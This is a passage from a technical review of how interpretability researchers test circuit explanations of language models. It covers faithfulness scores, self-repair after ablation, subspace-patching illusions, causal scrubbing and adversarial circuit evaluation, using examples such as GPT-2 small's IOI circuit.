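A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and a score above 1 means it overshoots, so a higher score does not always mean a better circuit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit that scored 3.48.

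Overshooting can also hide failures in an average. For example, m(empty) might be 0 on two prompts. On the first, the model's logit difference is 4.0 and the circuit's is 2.0, so the score is 0.5. On the second, the model's is 1.0 and the circuit's is 1.5, so the score is 1.5. The average score is a perfect 1, although the circuit's logit difference was off by 50% on both prompts. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 1.75 / 2.5 = 0.7. Both calculations are reasonable, and a reader who sees only "faithfulness" can't tell which was used.

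Miller and colleagues found both problems in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had averaged across prompts before calculating the score, and scoring each prompt separately gave substantially higher results. The circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. The score also rose when Miller and colleagues ablated connections between components instead of whole components, and fell when they used resampled values instead of averages. The median was well over 100% when they ablated individual connections at specific token positions, a version that follows the original hypothesis especially closely. Miller and colleagues suggest that if Wang and colleagues had seen scores like these, they would have had less confidence in the circuit and might have chosen different connections.

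The most extreme scores may be less alarming than they look. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that they tend to occur on prompts where the full model has hardly any preference, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. If the model's preference is 0.01 above the baseline and the circuit's is 0.21 above it, F is 21, yet the two differ by only 0.2. The raw differences are therefore worth reporting alongside the scores. When the model's preference is strong, though, a circuit that recovers only half of it still has a large error.

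### When an important part seems not to matter

A model may do almost as well without a component that was contributing a lot, because later components make up for the loss (self-repair). When Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit, backup heads took over some of the copying.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5, but replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have repaired the other 0.3.

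Rushing and Nanda tested seven models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and found self-repair in many heads in the later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head usually still did some harm. They found no typical percentage of repair across heads, and even for one head the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

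Some of the repair happens because a transformer divides its activations by a measure of their overall size before computing its final scores. Removing a head that pushed in the same direction as other components usually reduces this measure, so the other components' contributions are divided by a smaller number and affect the scores more. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

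Other repair comes from neurons that had been cancelling part of the head's effect. If a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued that much more of self-repair works like this. On their account, some later components oppose the ablated component all the time, and the ablation ends that opposition rather than triggering a new reaction.

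In the main task, language models judged statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail. In each of four models, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers then changed those neurons' activations by controlled amounts, called doses. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Leaving it at 6 is a dose of +1, setting it to the midpoint of 4 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 2 is a dose of −1. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. The dose from mean ablation varies between pairs, because the same average may be close to the midpoint of one pair and far from that of another.

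If later components switched on only when the signal disappeared, their contribution would stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues found that it followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here *own* is what the later component contributes at a dose of 0, and γ measures how strongly it depends on the ablated neuron. A component with a negative γ opposes the neuron's signal and is called a counterweight. Of 81 later units that the neurons could influence, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of ten testable heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

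This is good evidence against a backup system that switches on when a component fails, at least on this task. It is less certain that one rule explains most self-repair. Rushing and Nanda's opposing neurons fit the rule, but the 30% they attribute to the division step does not. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the repair they checked to that step, but they measured a different task in a different way. They also looked for counterweights mainly among units whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth, and three of the ten IOI heads did not follow the rule.

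On either account, a small drop after an ablation doesn't show that the component was doing little. Rushing and Nanda think circuit studies can often work despite this, because they only need to sort components into important and unimportant, and the most important ones usually stand out even after some repair. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified.

### When an irrelevant part seems to matter

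Suppose the invented head outputs 12 on every IOI sentence, whichever name comes first, so its output carries no information about the answer. But the later layers learned to work with a value near 12, and setting it to 0 might disrupt them so badly that the model fails. A researcher who saw only the failure could wrongly conclude that the head identifies names.

One way to check for this is to disturb the model by the same amount without removing any particular component. Kousar and Zia (2026) did this with image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They replaced a block's output with its average, which changes each number in the output by some amount. For comparison, they applied the same changes in shuffled order, so the disturbance had the same size and location but no longer matched what the block had computed.

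In the smallest version of the classifier MambaVision, the real and shuffled changes lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount. The difference, averaged over blocks, had a 90% interval of −0.044 to 0.016 percentage points. The test could detect differences, since ablating some blocks of another classifier, DeiT-Small, lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled version did. MambaVision's result is partly due to its robustness. Removing one block lowered its accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, so there was little damage that a block's content could account for.

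When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type together, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing them one at a time. Someone who tested only single blocks would have been too quick to assign them specific roles and would have underestimated how much the model relied on them together.

### Patching part of an activation

Information is often spread across many neurons, so researchers may want to change one direction in a component's activations and leave the rest alone. They can do this with activation patching, which copies the value along that direction from a run on another prompt. Even if the output changes as expected, the direction may not carry the information in normal use.

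Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong, starting with a network of three units. Given an input *x*, the units have the values *x*, 0 and *x*. The network multiplies these values by 0, 2 and 1 respectively and adds the results, so it returns *x*. This output comes entirely from the third unit. The first has no connection to the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies.

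Patching the direction that mixes the first two units equally, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been replaced, although the third unit hasn't changed. The patch produces this output because variation in the disconnected first unit switches on the dormant second unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on IOI. They used a training procedure, distributed alignment search, to look for a direction that carries the order of the names in the neurons of one MLP layer (a part of the transformer that processes each position separately). Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. Patching the direction they found reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that cannot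 affect the layer's output. Patching the whole layer increased the logit difference by 8%. In contrast, a direction in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) kept almost all of its effect when they removed the part that the Name Mover Heads don't read.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to both the test and the evidence. In the toy network, the third unit produces the output, yet it fails the same test. Patching its value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 5, but the patch gives only 1.8 once the part of that direction that cannot affect the output is removed. Because the test rejects the true pathway, it can't show that another pathway is an illusion.

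Wu and colleagues also argue that the IOI experiment found nothing. The patch made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, far below the rates they usually see when the method works. A large percentage fall in the logit difference may mean little if the difference was already small. In a further experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so Wu and colleagues doubt that those directions would work on any others.

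The objection to the test seems correct. Makelov and colleagues note that the roles in the toy network depend on the choice of axes. But the reply understates their IOI evidence. They tested the direction on new names and templates, so the result was not just overfitting to the training examples. The direction rarely changed the answer, but they argue that several components can share a signal, so one of them could matter without changing the answer on its own.

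Two of their findings also don't depend on the disputed test. The effect disappeared when they patched the whole layer, which gives the layer activations it really produces. They could also find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch can't show that training put the information there. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses the comparison with whole-component patching as its main check, but notes that even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine, had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream. A larger effect than the whole component's is therefore a warning sign, but it can't settle alone whether a direction is genuine.

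The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Wu and colleagues accept that this geometry will be common, but see it as a fact about distributed representations that researchers should want to discover. They are less convinced that it has misled anyone about a real language model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) offers a way to investigate this. It modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. Researchers then know which interventions work by an unnatural route, and can score methods for detecting those interventions.

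The word "illusion" seems fair when someone uses the patch to explain ordinary behaviour, since a dormant pathway doesn't contribute to the model's output on ordinary inputs. An engineer who only wants to change the output might not care, provided the patch also works on new inputs.

### Auditing single-head ablations

Even an ordinary ablation of one attention head can fail because of a coding error. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code meant to ablate single heads in GPT-2 small. Each attention layer places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The code set a head-sized slice to zero after this step, when every number in the slice could contain contributions from all 12 heads, so it did not ablate a single head. Huang corrected the code to zero the slice before the mixing.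 The two versions' estimates of the heads' importance were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

Accuracy can also fail to show an ablation's effect. In the main task, which tests copying, the model reads four random words, then the first three again, and should give the fourth. GPT-2 small got 99.5% right, so ablating a head could make it much less confident without changing many answers. It got 0% right on simple addition, used for comparison, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there. Huang therefore measured the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which can fall in both cases.

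Because some of the 144 heads would look important by chance, Huang chose the top five on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. In this test, ablating one of the five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which corresponds to cutting the probability by about a third. The average reduction was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 for another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five. None of the 2,000 sets had an average reduction as large as that of the chosen heads.

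Ablating these heads in GPT-2 harmed copying more than addition, but the gap was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078). The evidence was weaker in a larger repeat that Huang had committed to in advance (p = 0.274). The difference was clear in the smaller model DistilGPT2, so the result may depend on the model. Huang concludes that the GPT-2 experiment shows a real effect on copying, but doesn't show that the heads are specific to copying or what they compute.

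A well-controlled ablation supports a claim about the component removed, on the inputs tested, with the replacement used. In Huang's experiment, setting any of the five heads to zero makes GPT-2 small less likely, on average, to complete these short word sequences correctly, and the drop is larger than for randomly chosen heads. Huang did not try mean ablation or resampling, so some of the drop could come from the choice of zero as the replacement.

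## What does causal scrubbing test, and what does a pass prove?

Ablating an attention head can show that a model needs it, but most explanations also include a claim about what the head computes. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, wanted a test for both kinds of claim. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents the finished method.

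Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct. If a neuron only registers whether a number exceeds 3, the rest of the model should work equally well with the neuron's activation for 5 or for 8. The method makes such swaps throughout the model at once and measures how much worse the model performs.

### How the swaps work

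A researcher first writes the model as a graph whose nodes are computations and whose arrows carry results between them. The graph can split or group the model's parts in any way that leaves the outputs unchanged. The researcher then draws a second, usually much smaller graph of the proposed explanation and maps each of its nodes to a node of the model. Every arrow in the explanation must have a matching arrow in the model. Under the hypothesis, any model node left out of the mapping is irrelevant to the behaviour.

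The test checks whether the neuron's activations on any two inputs are interchangeable when the number exceeds 3 in both or in neither. This is weaker than the claim "this neuron represents whether the number exceeds 3", because the mapping doesn't define what a particular activation, such as 2.7, means.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that reads three numbers and must output true or false. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers and pass their results to D, which determines the output. Under the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D is true if either check is true. The hypothesis is also that C and the third number don't matter. The table compares two inputs, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both of which should produce "true".

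| Model node | Proposed role | On (5, 6, 7) | On (8, 0, 4) | Can the two activations be swapped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First number > 3 | True | True | Yes |
| B | Second number > 3 | True | False | No |
| C | None | – | – | Yes |
| D | A or B | True | True | Yes |

The test starts at the output and works back towards the input, choosing new inputs as it goes. One run that starts from (5, 6, 7) might go like this (the inputs after step 1 are invented):

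1. D is true on (5, 6, 7), so the test picks a random input on which D should also be true, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. D's own inputs now have to match (8, 0, 4). A's activation must come from an input whose first number exceeds 3, such as (9, 2, 1), and B's from an input whose second number doesn't, such as (1, 3, 8). C's can come from any input, such as (2, 2, 6).
3. Only the first number should matter to A, so the test keeps the 9 and takes the other two numbers from another random input. A might run on (9, 7, 5). In the same way, B keeps its 3 and might run on (0, 3, 2).
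4. The model computes D from these three activations, and the test compares the output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7), which is "true".

By the end, A, B and C have each run on different numbers, and none has run on (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is right, the output should still be "true", because 9 exceeds 3. The test repeats this for many starting inputs and averages the results.

Researchers can also test a formula for an activation. They write the activation as the formula's prediction plus an error, then swap the errors between inputs. If the formula captures everything that matters, these swaps don't worsen the model's performance.

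### Loss recovered

A model's loss measures how bad its predictions are, so lower is better. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* turns the loss after all the swaps into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, and L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps. L_shuffled is the loss when the intact model's outputs are scored against randomly shuffled correct answers. A score of 100% means the swaps left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means the model did as badly as if its outputs were unrelated to its inputs. The score can be negative or exceed 100%.

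Redwood Research chose shuffled answers as the baseline because someone who knows nothing about a model could only suppose that its outputs and inputs are unrelated. But this baseline is easy to beat if the model is confident, because shuffling its answers often makes them confidently wrong, which gives a much higher loss than a cautious guess.

### A parenthesis checker

The team first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and its nesting depth never falls below zero, so "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not. Earlier work by the team suggested that two of the model's attention heads do the counting and a third checks the depth.

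This account recovered 88% of the loss. The team had also noticed that the counting heads flag any string that starts with a closing parenthesis, and adding this detail to the account raised the score to 93%. The two versions of the counting check agree on most strings, so the team could not tell from the 88% score that the first version was slightly wrong.

The next hypotheses also specified where the heads get their information. For example, one hypothesis was that the counting heads rely on an earlier head that computes the share of parentheses that are open. Redwood Research reports 88% with these details for the counting heads, 84% with similar details for the depth head, and 72% with both.

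Detailed hypotheses tend to score lower because they allow more swaps. The 72% version combined up to 51 different inputs in one run. Of these, 42 fed the depth head, one for each position in the string. That head outputs "unbalanced" if it detects a fault at any position, so an error in the hypothesis that rarely affects the result at one position can affect it often across all 42.

The researchers later acknowledged that the 72% looks worse against a different baseline. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573, lower than the scrubbed model's 1.22. With a shuffled loss of 4.30 and a model loss of 0.0003, this constant guess would recover (4.30 − 0.573) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or about 87%.

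The researchers still thought the result was informative. The original model is very confident and stays confident after the swaps, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. They expected the scrubbed model to do much better than the constant guess if its outputs were rescaled, which would give it no new information about the string. One reader replied that, without extensive justification, nobody else should be expected to care about a score worse than a constant guess. The researchers' argument is plausible, but it rests on an expectation rather than a measurement. The 72% is useful for comparing hypotheses about this model, but it doesn't mean the team understood 72% of what the model does.

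### Induction heads

The team also tested an explanation of induction heads that other researchers had proposed. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated text. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", which the model splits into " D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "urs" again. An induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and makes it a more likely next token. In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, so "ley" is marked with "urs". The induction head uses that mark to find "ley" and copy it.

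Redwood Research tested this on a small language model with two attention layers, using text where copying was likely to help. On its scoring scale, 0% was the loss when the induction heads received an unrelated text as input (0.213), and 100% was the original loss (0.160), so these scores aren't comparable with those for the parenthesis checker.

| What the induction heads depend on, according to the hypothesis | Loss recovered |
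|---|---|
| The standard account | 35% |
| The same, plus the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| The same, but using the last three tokens to decide where to attend | 76% |
| The same, plus the full output of four first-layer heads | 91% |
| The 76% version, plus three first-layer heads treated as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

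The team preferred the 86% version to the 91% version because it explains more about how the model works. The 91% version lets four heads pass on whatever they compute without explaining what that is.

The parts of the standard account scored higher when tested separately than together. The claim about what the induction heads copy recovered 90%, the claim about the marks 79%, and the claim about what the heads look for 51%. The team asked some of the researchers who had described induction heads to guess the scores, and their guesses were roughly right, so they evidently didn't think the simple account was complete.

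These experiments tested which paths carry useful information, not what any activation means. None of the swaps depended on two inputs being equivalent in some respect, as 5 and 8 were in the three-number example.

### Scrubbing the IOI circuit

Alexandre Variengien, one of the researchers who found the IOI circuit, later tested it in a similar way. Variengien ran the paths in the circuit on the original sentence and everything else on a sentence with the same template but different names. The MLPs, which the original study did not try to explain, could still pass on information along every path. The model's preference for the right name fell to 50% of its original size, compared with 87% in the earlier test. In a stricter version that kept only direct connections between the heads in the circuit, the preference fell to 22%.

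The results varied greatly between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. But Variengien used 100 sentences, so the standard errors of the averages are about 6 points, too small for chance to explain the gap from 87%.

Variengien gives two likely reasons for it. Swapping in values from other sentences did more damage than swapping in averages, as the earlier test did. Scrubbing also restricts individual paths, whereas the earlier test kept whole heads and let signals travel between them by routes the explanation doesn't mention. Variengien became less confident in the explanation but didn't think the scores were low enough to cast serious doubt on it. The circuit may well be one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, even though many other paths matter and nobody has a short description of them.

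It is hard to say how good a score of 50% is. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, wrote a few months after it was published that he didn't really know what such numbers mean. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but he couldn't tell whether the explanations with much lower scores were good enough to use or too incomplete to be useful at all. He suggested judging them by whether they help people do something else, such as find inputs that fool the model, a standard close to Casper's.

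Shlegeris later said the method had mainly contributed negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another researcher replied that scrubbing had worked reasonably well on very small models, including a modular arithmetic model whose published explanation held up.

### Weight-sparse transformers

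Ordinary models may be too tangled for short explanations to pass. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried training less tangled ones at OpenAI. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. Only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models, so each neuron had few connections. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect them to compete with leading models.

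The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 small tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything else in the model held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit determines whether quoted text in code ends with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The circuit diagram has only 12 nodes and 9 connections.

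In general, the circuits did their tasks when the researchers fixed the rest of the model at its average activations, and the models did very badly when the researchers ablated only the circuits. So the circuits were both sufficient and necessary by the standard of mean ablation.

Gao and colleagues say that the circuits still aren't fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, which has two requirements. First, activations that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable. The researchers tested this by reducing every activation in a circuit to one of two values, which worked for some tasks but not others, partly because some activations carry information in their size. Second, nodes outside the circuit must be free to take any value they have in ordinary text. In early experiments, this requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

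Gao and colleagues argue that they lose little by using averages. An unusual average can affect the result only if the circuit depends on a node outside it, and then it should hurt performance much more often than help. Mean ablation would therefore tend to make a circuit look worse than it is. The model might also depend on the variation that averaging removes, but this is less of a concern because ablating the circuit does damage. Mean ablation also finds parts of a circuit that some other tests miss. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. Copying activations between two prompts with the same variable name would not reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name, because that part does the same thing in both. Even so, the researchers think full confidence will eventually require some version of causal scrubbing.

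Their argument would be stronger if they had chosen each circuit before ablating the rest, because a search that tries many combinations of ablations and keeps one that gives good results can find a combination that happens to help. Jacob Drori showed that this can happen in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). He trained small weight-sparse models on simple stories and used the same kind of search on a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods,", the circuit had to produce "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

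Even for sensible tasks, the circuits didn't always work as the full model did. In one circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, whereas in the full model it attended strongly to the name. In another, a node had negative activations for female names, but in the full model it had positive activations for male ones. Drori mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, and thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this way of finding circuits than against weight-sparse training, and they don't show how many of the OpenAI circuits have the same problem.

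A circuit that has not passed full causal scrubbing can still be useful. Another of the OpenAI circuits counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause errors. The full model did begin to close long nested lists with one bracket when they needed two, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

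### How a false hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing tests one demanding prediction of a hypothesis, that making all of these swaps together will leave the average result unchanged. If the prediction fails, something in the hypothesis is wrong or missing. But a false hypothesis can also pass the test, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

Causal scrubbing often does well on problems where researchers already know the right answer. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tested 24 hypotheses about a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. Each hypothesis put the digits in a different order. The correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers. The loss rose as hypotheses got more of the intermediate sums wrong, and it was about the same for hypotheses that differed only in ways that don't affect the sums.

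The easiest hypothesis to pass is that the whole model and every detail of the input matter. It allows no swaps that change anything, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. Vague hypotheses also pass somewhat more easily. For example, "this part sorts the list" will pass whichever sorting method the part uses.

A hypothesis can also pass because its errors cancel. *Practical Pitfalls* describes a program that should add up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Suppose someone wrongly claims that the program ignores this number. The test then replaces it with the last number of a random list. Half the time the number stays the same and the answer is still 2 too high. A quarter of the time 1 becomes −1, which lowers the answer by 2 and happens to make it right. In the remaining quarter −1 becomes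 1, and the answer is 4 too high. The average error is:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2

This is the same as before the swaps, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Cancellation is more likely when the model makes many mistakes, because swaps then have more chances to correct some of them.

Some false hypotheses make a model look better than it is. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a game in which a model is asked whether a number's code ends in 0 or 1, which it can't work out. Easy and hard rounds are equally common. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so guessing gains points on average. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so the model answers "I don't know" and scores 0.

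Now suppose someone claims that the model guesses in easy rounds but gives the right answer in hard ones. If the right answer in a hard round is 1, the test can swap in the model's output from any round where this claim predicts an output of 1. Half of these are hard rounds, where the model actually says "I don't know". The other half are easy rounds where it happened to guess 1, which earns 10 points when swapped into the hard round. The average score rises from 0.25 to about 2.6 points a round, even though the model is unchanged, because the test used the right answers to choose the swaps.

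In the parenthesis experiments, one hypothesis got a better score that it didn't deserve. An early hypothesis about the depth head scored 77%. The team then split the information at each position into four parts and drew them from different strings. This made the hypothesis more specific, which should have lowered the score, but the score rose to 84%. Some strings contained signs of imbalance that the hypothesis had missed, and mixing the strings diluted those signs. The team did not accept the higher score as evidence for the hypothesis.

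Scrubbing can change a network's outputs without changing its average loss. A reader of the appendix imagined a network that outputs sin(*x*), tested on data where the right answer is always 0. If the swaps turned the output into cos(*x*), the average squared error could stay the same and the hypothesis would score 100%. The reader suggested comparing the scrubbed outputs directly with the original ones. That would catch this error but, according to the reply, not every omission. If a network computes sin(*x*) + sin(*x*) − sin(*x*), a hypothesis that includes only the first term gives exactly the right output but misses the other two. Comparing outputs would also require the hypothesis to explain any random quirks in them, which researchers may not care about.

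The dataset may not contain the inputs needed to test a detailed hypothesis. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. A large collection of web text probably has only one such text. If the hypothesis allows swaps only between texts that match in all these places, the text can be swapped only with itself, and nothing changes. That part of the hypothesis then doesn't lower the score, even though the test hasn't checked it. Continuous quantities cause a similar problem, because the test requires exact matches and two inputs may never have exactly the same value.

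### Making the test harder to pass

Some of these problems have simple remedies. *Practical Pitfalls* recommends looking at the loss on each input as well as the average. In the adding program example, this would show that some errors had gone from 2 to 0 and others from 2 to 4. Researchers who can write or generate matching inputs don't have to find them in the dataset. For continuous quantities, Redwood Research has tried a version of the test that allows swaps between inputs with similar values, though it hasn't settled how to combine two such hypotheses.

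Researchers can penalise hypotheses for size so that they don't pass just by including the whole model. The Redwood team experimented with a computer search that penalised explanations for using more dimensions of the residual stream. Researchers who use such a penalty still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller explanation.

The team's most ambitious proposal is to let an opponent add details to a hypothesis. The combined hypothesis allows a swap only if both the original and the additions allow it. If some addition changes the score a lot, the original left out something important. In the parenthesis case, an opponent could add the requirement that the four parts at each position come from the same string. The score would return to 77%, showing that the improvement to 84% was an artefact.

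This would not catch the cancelling errors in the adding program, because the average error would still be 2 if the opponent added that the last number matters. A stricter version, suggested in a discussion of the method, uses the most damaging swap that the hypothesis allows instead of a random one. For the adding program, the test could always replace the last number with 1. Lists that already end in 1 would keep an error of 2, and the others would have an error of 4, so the average would rise to 3 and the false hypothesis would fail.

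A reply to Drori proposes something similar for circuits found by search. An opponent would try to make the circuit fail by choosing which nodes outside it to ablate and which to leave alone. A circuit could then no longer pass because of a lucky combination of ablations. However, an opponent with complete freedom could also make a good circuit fail by exploiting random noise in individual inputs, so the reply suggests making the opponent use the same choice of nodes for a whole batch of inputs.

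These methods are unfinished. According to the appendix, nobody yet knows how to combine two hypotheses that divide the model into parts in incompatible ways. An opponent's additions may also make an explanation too complicated for people to understand. The researchers suspect no efficient test could reject every false explanation. But Drori thinks causal scrubbing may already be too strict. If so, adding an opponent would make it even harder for a rough but useful explanation to pass.

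A pass also applies only to the kind of input in the dataset. Suppose every sentence in a dataset mentions either both a doctor and a hospital or neither. The test can't show whether a neuron detects doctors or hospitals, because both hypotheses allow the same swaps. They make different predictions for a sentence that mentions only a doctor, but the dataset contains no such sentence. Similarly, the parenthesis checker's scores come from random strings, on which the model is almost perfect, and leave out the deliberately difficult strings that it was also trained on and often gets wrong.

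Testing on more varied inputs would help, but a component may do different jobs on different inputs, so an explanation covering them all could be much longer. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) therefore tests whether people can understand single weights, rather than whole circuits, across everything the model was trained on.

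## Does a circuit found on one set of prompts explain others?

Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit on sentences from the same 15 templates they used to find it. Its high score on those sentences doesn't show that GPT-2 small uses the same circuit, or the same three steps, on sentences with a different structure.

Even on the original templates, Wang and colleagues found evidence that the circuit was incomplete. If a circuit contains every component the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave both with similar preferences. This held when they removed heads at random or by role. But when they searched for the heads whose removal would make the two differ most, they found sets that left the preferences up to 3.09 apart, compared with an original preference of 3.56.

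Casper's counterexample came from outside the templates. Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the model must name the person Bob then gives a pair to. The three-step recipe rules out repeated names, so it gives "Alice", who is named once, while "Bob" and "Charlie" are each named twice. GPT-2 small correctly gives "Charlie". One example can't show which heads the model used, and the circuit may have taken part, but the recipe is clearly not a general account of how GPT-2 small identifies a recipient.

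### Ordinary prompts on which the circuit fails

In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. Besides IOI, they tested a "greater-than" circuit, with which GPT-2 small completes the end date of an event that began in, say, 1732, and a "docstring" circuit, with which a four-layer model names the next argument in the description of a Python function. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

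D = Σ M(t) × ln[M(t) / C(t)]

Here *t* runs over all possible next tokens, and M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to each. D is 0 if the two probabilities are equal for every token. If the model were certain of one token and the circuit gave it a probability of 1%, D would be ln(100), or about 4.6.

They ablated everything outside the circuit by resampling. In the main test, the replacements could come from any prompt for the same task. In a milder test, closer to how researchers had found these circuits, the replacement prompt had to match the original in some details, such as the place and the object in an IOI sentence. Each test covered a million pairs of prompts.

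| Circuit | Average D, any replacement | Worst D, any replacement | Average D, matched | Worst D, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The replacements in the main test bring in the wrong place and object as well as the wrong names, which may seem unfair. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that nothing in the explanation of the IOI circuit depends on places or objects, so changing them should do no harm. However, D compares the probabilities of all tokens, while the explanation covers only the choice between two names. In many of the worst cases in the main test, the circuit's top answer was "them", which is a different kind of failure from choosing the wrong person.

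The worst cases in the milder test are harder to excuse. One involves an ordinary sentence of the kind the circuit is supposed to explain: Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house, and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model correctly predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence.

Seven of the ten worst sentences in the milder test involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. That can't be the full explanation, because four of the ten worst cases in the main test involve a basketball. All ten in the milder test also contain the phrase "had a lot of fun", so the wording may matter too. Their dataset has only eight objects, and the circuit could do worse on other objects.

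The greater-than circuit did much better. In the milder test, its top answer was a permissible year even in its ten worst cases. So a large gap between average and worst case isn't inevitable, although a random sample can't establish the true worst case. They calculate that about 1,300 independent samples are enough to put a fairly tight limit on the 95th percentile of D with 95% confidence, and that a similar limit on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000.

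### Repeating the other name

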